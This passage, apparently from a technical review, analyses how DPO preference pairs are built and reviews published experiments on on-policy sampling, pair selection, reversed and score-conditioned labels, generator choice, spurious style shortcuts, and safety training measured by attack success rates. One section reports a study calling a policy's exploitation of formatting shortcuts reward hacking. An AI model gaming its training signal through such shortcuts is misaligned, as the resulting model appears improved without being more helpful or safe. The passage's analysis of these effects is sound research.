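When the chosen responses were good, adding about 4,200 on-policy pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 4.9 points, and adding twice as many did no better. In the tier experiment, changing every rejected response in the pool had moved the win rate by only 2.9 points. When the chosen responses were poor, the gain was 1.9 points, measured from the low tier's win rate of 25.8 without on-policy pairs. The true gain may be 1.0, because the average chosen score that Pan and colleagues give for these runs, −4.18, belongs to their medium tier, whose win rate without on-policy pairs was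 26.7.

Since pair count and steps were equal, the gain comes from what the new pairs contain, and their closeness to the policy is the most likely explanation. Better chosen responses could also explain part of the gain, because the procedure in the paper's appendix can replace the chosen response, although the main text describes only the rejected responses as on-policy. But the poor pool gained less, whereas better chosen responses should have helped it more, since the model's best response out of eight would beat a poor chosen response more often than a good one.

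A small share of data drawn from the policy as it trains may be enough. When Pan and colleagues kept the best chosen responses and drew every rejected response from the policy during training, the win rate was 37.6, slightly below the 39.4 from a 10% share. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups also differ in how they pick the rejected response.

### One pair from many samples

A developer can have the policy write many responses to each prompt and keep two, usually the one with the highest reward score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that increasing the number of samples eventually made the trained model worse, even though more samples should give better chosen responses and wider gaps between the two scores. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2 with 5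 samples per prompt, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

To find out why, they drew 200 samples per prompt and marked seven positions among the scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations either side of the mean. Pairing these positions in every possible way gave 21 pools, and they trained four models on each. Every pool had one pair per prompt and every run lasted one epoch, so the number of pairs and training steps stayed the same while the choice of pairs varied between pools.

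Suppose 20 responses to one prompt receive scores of 4, 6, 8, 9, seven 10s, six 11s, two 12s and one 13. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2. The usual rule pairs the 13 with the 4. Xiao and colleagues got better results by rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean, here the 6. With 200 samples, this change raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 43.1 to 48.1.

They repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt:

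| Rejected response | Highest score chosen | Two deviations above the mean chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Two deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| One deviation below the mean | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| One deviation above the mean | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Two deviations above the mean | 28.4 | – |

When the highest-scoring response is the chosen one, rejecting any response from the mean down to two standard deviations below it works about equally well. The differences within that range are small enough to be noise, so two deviations may not be a special value. The extremes do much more damage. Rejecting the lowest-scoring response lowers performance by about seven points, and rejecting one almost as good as the chosen response lowers it by about 20. This limits Pan and colleagues' conclusion that rejected responses matter little, because their pools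 avoided such narrow gaps in score.

Xiao and colleagues explain why pairs that included the lowest-scoring response failed by calculating that a very large difference in reward scores saturates the loss. The ordinary DPO loss doesn't take those scores as inputs, however, so the calculation doesn't apply directly. Their training curves are more informative, showing that the loss fell furthest on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which means that the policy separated them easily. These pairs' margins probably grew early and their gradient weights shrank, after the policy had learned mostly to avoid a kind of bad response that it seldom wrote anyway.

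For practical use, they suggest choosing the highest-scoring of all the samples and rejecting the lowest-scoring of five picked at random. In the example with 20 scores, those five include the score of 4 a quarter of the time. With 200 samples, they include the worst response only 2.5% of the time. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so this shortcut is closer to rejecting a response one standard deviation below the mean than two. With this method, all four models generally improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly after 100.

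The benefit may be small for the amount of extra sampling. With 400 samples per prompt, Xiao and colleagues' best-known comparison run scored 49.1, against 45.2 for their own run with five. But in earlier experiments for SimPO, a variant of DPO, ordinary DPO had scored 48.2 on the same model with five samples. Sampling 80 times as much therefore added roughly one to four points, depending on which five-sample result is the baseline.

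### Reversed pairs with rewritten prompts

A response that breaks an instruction can be a good answer to a different request. If a prompt asks for exactly two bullet points and the model writes three sensible ones, an ordinary preference pair labels that response as rejected. Since the same parameters handle all prompts, training on that pair may make the policy less likely to write three bullet points even for a user who wants three. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counters this by adding a second pair with the same two responses, the labels swapped, and a new prompt that the failed response satisfies.

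The experiment started with 2,000 prompts whose constraints a program can check, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered each one three times. Of the 6,000 responses, 2,428 met at least half of their constraints but not all. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied hints, Qwen used them to correct its own responses, and the 1,443 accepted corrections became the chosen responses of ordinary, or forward, pairs. Gemini then wrote new prompts for failed responses that were truthful, coherent and complete. A further check accepted 282 of 316 candidates as reverse pairs, which made up 16% of the final pool.

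Wang and colleagues compared the pools after 100 steps with batches of 32. By then the policy had gone through the forward-only pool 2.2 times and the enlarged pool, which held more pairs, 1.9 times. The researchers also made two other versions that kept the 282 reverse pairs but changed their prompts. In one, they shuffled the new prompts among the pairs so that the prompts no longer matched the responses. In the other, they mechanically edited the violated constraints in the original prompt, without describing what the failed response had achieved.

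| Pool | IFBench | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 33.6 | 87.2 | 69.5 |
| Forward pairs only | 34.4 | 87.4 | 66.1 |
| With reverse pairs, shuffled prompts | 33.2 | 88.3 | 68.3 |
| With reverse pairs, edited prompts | 32.6 | 88.6 | 69.3 |
| With reverse pairs, matched prompts | 35.5 | 90.3 | 70.5 |

Multi-IF tests instruction following over three turns of conversation in eight languages. By the third turn, forward-only training had made the model worse than no DPO at all. Adding matched reverse pairs raised its score above that of the model without DPO, and reverse pairs with shuffled prompts gave half as large a gain over forward-only training. About half of the benefit on this test may therefore come from adding any pairs that oppose the forward labels, and the rest from matching the prompts to the pairs. On IFBench, only the matched prompts improved on forward-only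 training.

The single-run scores probably exaggerate the effect on IFEval. Across three seeds, the average score was 87.8 with forward pairs alone and 88.8 with the reverse pairs added, a gain of one point instead of three.

A more direct test used 146 held-out response pairs under prompts that the failed response satisfied. After forward-only training, the reward margin correctly favoured the failed response in only 6.8% of pairs, so the policy had learned to prefer the corrected response almost regardless of the prompt. The mechanically edited prompts raised this figure to 32.9%, and the matched prompts raised it to 62.3%. Even with the matched prompts, the average margin was barely above zero, so the reverse pairs mostly cancelled the preference for the corrected response without teaching a strong preference for the failed one. Adding 282 duplicates of forward pairs left the figure at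 6.8%, which rules out pair count as the cause of the gains. This control measured reward margins, so it does not rule out an effect of pair count on benchmark scores.

Forward-only training also made responses longer, a side effect that the reverse pairs reduced. The average response on IFBench grew from 1,584 tokens to 5,920 with forward-only training and to 2,565 with the enlarged pool. Wang and colleagues suggest that the forward-only model wrote longer responses to cover more constraints.

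More reverse pairs are not always better. At 10 reverse pairs per 100 forward ones, the IFBench average was 35.3, about the same as at the main ratio of 19.5 per 100. At 30 per 100 it fell to 32.8, below forward-only training. Only 282 reverse pairs had been accepted, so reaching that ratio must have meant dropping forward pairs, repeating reverse ones or relaxing the checks. Those changes may also have contributed to the drop.

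### Relabelled pairs with a score in the prompt

Reversed labels can also carry information about quality that ordinary DPO ignores. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turns each pair of responses already scored by a judge into two pairs. If the scores were 9 and 8, the prompt in one new pair specifies a score of 9, and the better response is labelled as chosen. The prompt in the other specifies a score of 8, and the label is reversed. After training, the developer prompts the model for the highest possible score, such as 10.

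These labels follow from the reward −(g − r)², where g is the requested score and r is the response's actual score. When the prompt requests an 8, the response that scored 8 gets a reward of 0 and the one that scored 9 gets −1. If the prompt did not state the requested score, the two labels would contradict each other and the best margin would be zero. Stating it lets the policy learn what distinguishes the responses without learning that the response that scored 8 is bad in general.

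Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which ordinary DPO cannot distinguish a good chosen response from a poor one. Three responses score 9, 1 and 0, and the pool contains two pairs, 9 over 0 and 1 over 0. Neither pair compares the 9 with the 1, so a policy that always writes the 1 fits the labels as well as one that always writes the 9. When the prompts include the scores, a request for 9 and a request for 1 have different correct responses.

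The relabelled pool has twice as many pairs, so one epoch takes twice as many steps. A fair test therefore has to give ordinary DPO the same amount of training and give its model the same request for a top-scoring answer, because that wording might help by itself. Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and two similar tests for several models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their ablations indicate that the larger pool does not fully explain the gains. They also found that a model already trained with DPO improved further after another round on the relabelled pairs. That round used the same UltraFeedback responses and scores, which suggests that ordinary DPO had left some of their information unused.

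Top scores are rare in most pools, so the policy still has to extrapolate what a 10 looks like, mainly from lower-scoring responses. The method also inherits the judge's biases more directly than ordinary DPO does. If the judge gives longer responses higher scores, asking the policy for a 10 partly means asking for a longer response.

### More pairs from the same prompts

The easiest way to enlarge a pool is to make several pairs from each prompt that has several responses. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, tried this with GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The model was given three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and had to write the rest. Each pair used Shakespeare's own lines as the chosen response and one of the model's attempts as the rejected response.

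With one rejected continuation for each of 65 prompts, DPO scored 0.28 points higher than SFT on chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a continuation shares with the original poem. With five rejected continuations per prompt, 325 pairs in all, no checkpoint beat the SFT model. Feng and Yang conclude that repeating a narrow set of prompts made training unstable.

The comparison changed both the number of pairs and the number of training steps. In batches of 8, one epoch takes 9 steps on the small pool and 41 on the large one. The small pool gave its best result after four epochs, or about 36 steps. Training on the large pool passed that point before its first checkpoint, so an earlier checkpoint might have shown a gain. For rejected responses, the small pool used the continuation least similar to Shakespeare's, while the large pool used the five most similar ones that passed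 a filter. The test set had only 12 poems, and the standard deviation of scores across random seeds was about 0.28, the same size as the gain. The loss printed in the paper also omits the reference model. The experiment is too weak to show that extra pairs per prompt are useless.

Feng and Yang give better evidence for the value of new prompts, though on a different task, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to recognise paraphrased questions. Two passes over 283,000 examples gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 86.2. Twenty passes over a tenth as many examples, the same number of training steps, gave about 82.9. Because the comparison used SFT and repeated whole examples, it is only indirect evidence that new prompts help with preference pairs.

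Adding new prompts also has diminishing returns. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on pools of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 pairs, with roughly one question per pair. The pairs came from the model's own answers, which a verifier judged. Results improved up to about 20,000 pairs and then levelled off, falling slightly on two of the reasoning tests. The paper attributes this to redundancy and the verifier's mistakes. All training settings stayed fixed while the pool grew, so longer training could also have contributed.

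### Human and synthetic pairs on one budget

Synthetic pairs cost so little that developers rarely have to choose between equal numbers of human and synthetic pairs. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared them at equal budgets instead. It priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30 and a synthetic one at about 1 cent for general helpfulness or 2 cents for summarisation. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu model wrote the synthetic responses and Qwen-3-32B judged them. Each run used SFT on the chosen responses, then DPO on the pairs.

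Synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, and spending more on it then stopped helping. Human data overtook it on helpfulness only at $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, and only for two of three models, and it never overtook it on summarisation. Training on a small number of human pairs could make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs and 53% after training on 12,000.

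Banerjee and colleagues then split $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% on human data. Synthetic pairs cost far less, so they make up much more of each mix than their share of the budget suggests. On helpfulness, 95% of the money buys 9,500 human pairs, and the remaining 5% buys about 64,000 synthetic ones. Synthetic pairs are still the majority when 99% of the money goes to human data.

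On average, almost no mix beat the better of the two pure sources. For Llama-3.1-8B on summarisation, every mix had a win rate between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic run. Every mix contained at least 6,700 synthetic pairs, and about 5,200 on their own were enough for most of the synthetic gain, so a shortage of synthetic data can't explain the lower win rates. The human pairs must therefore have moved the model away from what it would have learned from the synthetic pairs alone, perhaps mainly during SFT, where the model imitates both kinds of summary.

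These runs differed in both the number of pairs and the number of training steps, and picking the best synthetic run from several budgets gives pure synthetic data a slight advantage. The results also depend on a language-model judge, which may favour model-written style. Two human annotators agreed on only 60% of 50 summarisation comparisons, so human preferences are not a clear standard for checking the judge. The experiment still shows that adding a source that works well alone can lower a model's score.

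### Pairs added in rounds

Each round of iterative DPO adds newly labelled responses from the current policy to the pool. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds with Llama 3.2 3B on 12,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and reversed a random share of the labels to see how errors build up. The figures are win rates against the SFT model. In the last column, the reference model is a weighted average of earlier policies instead of the latest one.

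| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, averaged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |

With clean labels, each round raised the win rate, though by less each time. With 10% of the labels reversed, the third round undid part of the gain. The drop of 1.8 points could be noise, but on prompts from UltraFeedback, which the model had not trained on, the win rate fell by more, from 57.4 to 51.1. With 50% reversed, the labels contain no information, and the win rate stayed near 50, as expected.

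The reference model seems to be a large part of the problem. In standard iterative DPO, each round uses the policy from the previous round as its reference. If the reward stays the same, each round applies the multiplier exp(r/β) from the formula for the best policy again. After three rounds the multiplier is exp(3r/β), the same as for a single round with β a third as large, so the restraint on the policy weakens with every round. Averaging earlier policies into the reference pulls it back towards the starting policy. This raised the third-round win rate by 8.7 points at 10% noise and by 6.9 points with clean labels, so the averaging does more than correct for label errors.

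Each round also adds about 1,500 training steps, and no run in the comparison trains for all 4,500 steps on the first round's pairs. The gain from round 1 to round 2 could therefore come from fresh responses or from more training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which applies DPO to a model that translates another model's internal activations into text, has a related control. Further SFT on the chosen responses alone brought only marginal gains, while DPO on the pairs brought much larger ones. Repeated rounds, up to six, helped less and less, and the outputs became more repetitive, so the developers picked the checkpoint with the best validation score instead of the last one.

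Repeated rounds of DPO can also amplify a trait that nobody scores. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait by training it to prefer 100 example responses over its own. The trained model then wrote the chosen responses for the next cycle of DPO. Two of the traits grew from cycle to cycle, "lucky" in most settings and "bliss" in some runs. They sometimes became extreme, and sentences became much shorter as they grew. As in the experiment with section headings, a consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses moved the policy well past its starting examples.

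## Experiments on which models write the responses

Language models differ in habits that have little effect on the quality of their answers, such as how often they use bullet points. If a developer takes every chosen response from one model and every rejected response from another, as in delta learning, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. The policy can then lower the DPO loss by picking up the chosen model's habits, whether or not its answers get better. A property that predicts the label without making a response better is called a spurious feature.

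Curci and colleagues argue that a single pair of generators is a poor source of preference data because of spurious features. Their results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who used responses from two small models to match the results of expensive judged pools.

### How a habit gives away the label

Suppose that 80% of the chosen responses in a pool contain bullet points and 30% of the rejected ones do. A guesser sees the two responses from a pair in random order, knows only which of them contain bullet points, and has to say which one is chosen. The best strategy is to pick the response with bullet points if only one has them, and otherwise to toss a coin. If the two generators write independently, the possible cases are:

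- In 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, only the chosen response has bullet points, and the guess is right.
- In 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of pairs, only the rejected response has them, and the guess is wrong.
- In the remaining 38%, both or neither have them, and the coin is right half the time.

The guesser is right in 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs. If a share p of the chosen responses and a share q of the rejected ones show a feature, the same calculation gives an accuracy of

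p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q).

When the feature is more common among rejected responses, the guesser picks the response without it, so the general formula is ½ + ½|p − q|. Curci and colleagues derive it for independent generators, but it holds without that assumption. The share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share in which only the rejected one has it, always equals p − q.

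Adding more pairs from the same two generators leaves this accuracy at 75%. Several habits together predict the label better than any one of them, and a guesser who counts three independent habits of this strength would be right about 90% of the time. In DPO, pairs that the policy can separate by such shortcuts soon reach large margins and lose most of their gradient weight, which leaves little training signal for learning anything harder.

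An average over the whole pool can also hide a shortcut. Suppose the chosen generator uses bullet points in 80% of coding answers and 30% of mathematics answers, while the rejected generator uses them in 30% and 80%. With equal numbers of coding and mathematics prompts, 55% of the responses on each side have bullet points, so bullet points appear unrelated to the label. But within each subject, guessing the label from whether a response has bullet points is right 75% of the time. Because the policy is conditioned on the prompt, it can learn to use bullet points for code and avoid them in mathematics.

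### When a varied pool helps

With many generators, p − q becomes an average over all the pairs, and gaps in opposite directions cancel. If p is 80% and q is 30% for half the pairs, and the reverse for the other half, bullet points no longer predict the label.

Even with only two generators, a judge can weaken the shortcut because it sometimes picks the generally weaker model's response. If a judge that ignores formatting picks the bullet-loving model's response in 70% of pairs, then 65% of chosen responses and 45% of rejected ones have bullet points, and the shortcut's accuracy falls from 75% to 60%.

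Varying the generators doesn't help if strong models generally use more bullet points than weak ones, or if the judge is biased towards bullet points. The generators also have to vary within each subject, since a pool that uses one pair of models for code and another for mathematics still has a shortcut in each.

A combination of features can predict the label even when no single feature does. Suppose two models write the chosen responses, one using both bullet points and bold text and the other using neither, while two models write the rejected responses, one using only bullet points and the other only bold text. Each feature appears in half of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones, but a policy can identify every chosen response by using the two features together. The proof that variety helps applies to one feature at a time, so it doesn't rule this out.

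### The same prompts with new responses

To test single pairs of models, Curci and colleagues started from the preference pool made for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute. Many models had written the pool's responses, and a language-model judge had ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts, generated new responses with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. Each DPO run lasted 1,000 steps with a batch size of 128.

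Six chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were trained separately on the original and new pools, and their scores were averaged over seven benchmarks. Training on the original pool raised every model's average, by 0.5 to 3.8 points, and always gave a higher average than training on the new pool. With the new pool, three models improved by 0.2 to 1.6 points and the other three got worse, one by 3.0 points.

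The prompts might have suited OLMo 2 1B better than these models, so Curci and colleagues also trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the pool was designed for. They used five pairs of generators, including Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B and OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B. The original pool raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points from 38.75, while the single-pair pools lowered it by 0.14 on average. On IFEval, the changes were +7.8 and −0.3.

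These results show that single pairs can do much worse than a judged pool, but not why. Replacing the original responses removed both the variety of generators and the judge, and probably also changed the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses.

Curci and colleagues cite the training curves as evidence of shortcuts. With data from a single pair of generators, the share of pairs in which the chosen response got the higher implicit reward was about 27 percentage points greater, but the benchmark scores were lower. They call this reward hacking because they argue that the two pools had the same underlying quality differences. But the responses were different, so the quality differences probably were too. A judge's inconsistent labels would also be harder to fit than a fixed rule.

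### Tests for length and style

Length is the easiest spurious feature to measure. In the original pool, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs. The share was 82% for Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B and 87% for the Gemma pair, but only 44% for OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B. If length were the main problem, the OLMo pair should have worked much better than the Gemma pair. Across the five models that Curci and colleagues trained on both, the average gain was 0.7 points with the OLMo pair and 0.3 with the Gemma pair, a small difference given the usual noise.

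They then tested formatting on answers to GSM8K problems. A program recorded 11 features of each answer, such as bullet points, bold text, boxed results and the number of mathematical symbols. They used a logistic regression to distinguish chosen from rejected answers using only these features. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so chance would be 50%. The AUROC was 83% for an OLMo pair with little difference in length and 100% for another pair, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can be.

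The features were clearly strong enough to serve as a shortcut on mathematics problems. But Curci and colleagues didn't run the classifier on the judged pool, so the test doesn't show that single pairs are easier to separate. Some formatting may also reflect quality. If a prompt requires a boxed answer and the smaller model often omits the box, the box predicts the label because the response that includes it follows the prompt.

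### Nine generators without a judge

Curci and colleagues also built a pool with nine generators and no judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by their average scores on IFEval, GSM8K and the coding benchmark MBPP. For each pair, they took responses from two different tiers and used the higher tier's response as the chosen one.

Top-tier responses are always chosen and bottom-tier ones always rejected, while middle-tier responses are chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. The middle tier's features therefore cancel out, leaving two-thirds of the gap between the top and bottom tiers. If 80% of top-tier responses and 30% of bottom-tier ones have bullet points, the accuracy is 67%, compared with 75% for a single pair with the same rates.

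An earlier version used seven models to write the responses, always treating those from the three large models as chosen and those from the four smaller ones as rejected. The table shows changes in the average score over seven benchmarks.

| Model trained | Judged pool | Single pairs, average of five | Seven generators | Nine generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
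| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

The nine-generator pool beat the average single pair for three of the four models but scored well below the judged pool. Most of the improvement came from IFEval, where the nine-generator pool raised scores by 2.3 to 9.1 points. On the other six benchmarks combined, it beat the single pairs for two models and did worse for the other two.

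Sorting the generators by IFEval score may explain this pattern even if their variety had no effect. The top tier included Gemma2-27B, which scored 77%, and the bottom tier included Qwen2-0.5B, which scored 16%. Many pairs therefore contrasted a response that followed the instructions with one that didn't, and just two generators with the same gap in scores might have worked as well.

### The same responses with different labels

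A cleaner comparison keeps the responses fixed and changes only the labels. Huang and Goyal did this with their mixed pool of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B responses, comparing the reward model's labels with the rule that always chose Gemma's. They also trained on pools from one generator at a time. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

| Training pool | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
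|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 13.3 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model's labels | 14.1 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| Mistral only, reward model's labels | 15.5 | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| Gemma only, reward model's labels | 15.9 | 13.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama-2's own responses, reward model's labels | 22.4 | 16.8 | 16.7 |

When Gemma's responses were always the chosen ones, two of the three scores were lower than the untrained model's. The trained model also picked up Gemma's style. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most in its answers, five were parts of emojis, and most of the others were formatting marks such as those for bold text. These kinds of token were more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's.

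GPT-4o-mini then compared answers from before and after training and named the three most prominent differences in each case. With the reward model's labels, 29% of these differences were improvements in a relevant quality such as helpfulness or correctness, compared with 19% when Gemma was always chosen. Always choosing Gemma also halved the average reward gap, so weaker quality information could explain part of the decline.

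Results from the single-generator pools suggest that differences unrelated to quality also affect training. The Gemma-only pool had a smaller average gap in reward-model score than the mixed pool with the same kind of labels, yet it gave better results on every benchmark except MT-Bench, where the two were almost equal. Two responses from the same model share most stylistic traits, so their remaining differences are more likely to concern quality.

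In a smaller test, Huang and Goyal paired human-written GSM8K solutions with Llama-2's own attempts, always labelling the human one as preferred. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The trained model wrote more digits, which were also more common in the human solutions, and tended to repeat meaningless calculations.

### Safety training on a model's own responses

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared sources of responses for general use and for safety. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on 10,000 prompts at a time. In one set of pools, the rejected response always came from the model being trained, and the preferred response came from a person, GPT-4o or a larger model. In others, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a group of models or from several attempts by the model being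 trained.

The abstract says that responses from several models improve performance on general tasks, but the paper's results show almost no difference. Each trained model's average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness varied by at most two percentage points between pools.

The safety pools gave very different results. The prompts came from SafeRLHF, a dataset with many harmful requests, and the test used 100 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, so lower is safer.

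| Training pool | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen over own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o over own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Larger model over own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Best over worst, six models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Best over worst, 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
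| Original human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Own best over own worst | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

Every model was safest after training on its own responses, and the pools that always rejected those responses did worst. Much of this difference probably comes from using a reward model as the judge, since it could favour a refusal over a harmful answer. The fixed rules would reject a model's own refusal even when the other response was less safe.

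The advantage of a model's own responses over the 11-model pool is less certain, because the ranking reverses on a different test. Wang and colleagues also used a keyword test, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. On that test, the 11-model pool did better for five models and tied for the sixth. For Mistral v0.3, attacks succeeded 12% of the time with the 11-model pool and 68% with the model's own responses. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, since keyword tests miss refusals that are worded unusually.

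In Razin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, safety training on a model's own responses reduced refusals, because most pairs compared two refusals. The models in *More is Less* had been through only supervised fine-tuning, with SafeRLHF as half of the data, and probably wrote a more varied mix of refusals and harmful answers. A reward model could then be used to select pairs whose responses differed in safety.

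Wang and colleagues looked for shortcuts by training a linear classifier to separate chosen from rejected responses. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the classifier's scores for the two sides hardly overlapped, and the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps. When the responses were a model's own, the scores overlapped and the loss fell slowly. Across all models and pools, attacks succeeded least often when the two sides were moderately separable. Pools in which the two sides were very hard to separate also gave worse results, perhaps because their labels held little information about safety.

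A model hasn't necessarily learned the wrong thing just because the chosen and rejected responses in its training data are easy to tell apart. If every chosen response were a refusal and every rejected one a harmful answer, a classifier could easily separate them by the behaviour the developer wanted to teach.

### Attempts to remove the features

The best test of the shortcut explanation would be to remove the spurious features from a pool and train on it again. Curci and colleagues considered this impractical for a large, varied pool because these features differ by subject and nobody can list them all in advance.

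Wang and colleagues tested a pool in which human-chosen responses were preferred over the model's own. Training on it gave an attack success rate of 51%. They then removed three suspected features from the pool, one at a time. The rate was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they stripped out list symbols, stray speaker labels and similar marks, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these features by itself explains the poor safety. But no experiment removed all the features that made the pairs separable, so other shortcuts may have remained.

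*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) takes a more direct approach, designed for training on factual knowledge. It adds pairs whose responses differ in style but not in factual accuracy, and labels them to reverse the style preference in the original pairs. If 60% of the pairs differ in accuracy and 40% only in style, each style pair gets a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which makes the average style difference zero at the start of training. The style differences don't fully cancel if the two groups contain different shares of multiple-choice and free-text answers, for the same reason that a pool-wide average can hide opposite habits in code and mathematics. Style can also affect training through its correlation with accuracy, even when its average difference is zero.

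### Why single pairs worked elsewhere

Geng and colleagues had their most comparable success with OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a larger relative of OLMo2-1B-SFT. Training it on pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B worked as well as training it on the original judged pool. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 5.0 points on IFEval and 7.1 on GSM8K, while the 1-billion-parameter model changed by −0.3 and +0.5 on the same benchmarks, so the choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the conflict. Model size could matter, but the smaller model learned from preference pairs when they came from the judged pool.

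The strength of the rejected generator relative to the trained model may matter more. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, the rejected generator, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, scored 66% on GSM8K and the model in training scored 74%. OLMo2-1B-SFT scored 52%, but three of the five pools used to train it took their rejected responses from stronger models. One used Gemma2-9B (80%), and two used OLMo2-1B-Instruct (67%), the finished version of the same model. All three pools lowered the trained model's average, while the two with Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected generator raised it slightly. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that training can do harm when both responses are much better than the model's own.

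The policies may also have learned different things from the rejected responses. Curci and colleagues discarded any response that reached the length limit, so their pools lacked the endless repetition that Geng and colleagues' policy may have learned to avoid.

The two teams also tuned training differently. Geng and colleagues used batches of 32 and tried pools of 100,000 to about 265,000 pairs, or roughly 3,100 to 8,300 steps, while Curci and colleagues used a fixed 1,000 steps. Both found that low learning rates worked best. Curci and colleagues first tried rates up to 1 × 10⁻⁶ on single pairs, which often did serious damage, then extended the search down to 1 × 10⁻⁸. At 1 × 10⁻⁸, 1,000 steps may barely change a model, which could explain some of their near-zero results.

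Geng and colleagues' relabelling test suggests that shortcuts did little harm in their setting. GPT-4o reversed about a fifth of the size-based labels, which should have weakened any link between the generators' habits and the label, but GPT-4o's labels worked no better than the size-based ones. In Huang and Goyal's experiment, a reward model disagreed with the fixed labels on about 30% of pairs, and its labels gave clearly better results. Fixed labels may therefore be safe only when the chosen generator is better on nearly every prompt.

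Safety is a separate risk, since jailbreak resistance fell in Geng and colleagues' experiments. However, developers can use more than one kind of pair. According to Curci and colleagues, the Olmo 3 developers found that judged pairs and pairs labelled by model size provide complementary information.

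## What audits of released preference pools found

Most of the experiments so far used pools that researchers built to isolate one factor. Developers who release a model combine many sources and choose the mix by trial and error. The Allen Institute for AI has published the pools it used to train two of its model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, along with many of the tests it used to design those pools. Other researchers have checked the labels in released pools pair by pair, using a reward model.

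### The Tülu 3 pool

The Tülu 3 developers published their preference pool in November 2024. They built most of it with an updated version of the UltraFeedback method, replacing older generators with newer ones (such as Llama 2 with Llama 3.1) and adding several stronger models. GPT-4o scored the responses on UltraFeedback's four criteria, and the developers paired each prompt's top response with a random lower-scoring one. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models got slightly different mixes.

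| Prompts | Pairs | 8B mix | 70B mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused from SFT, both responses from other models | 96,911 | yes | yes |
| Reused from SFT, one response from the Tülu SFT model | 19,444 | yes | yes |
| Older SFT instructions with added constraints | 65,530 | yes | yes |
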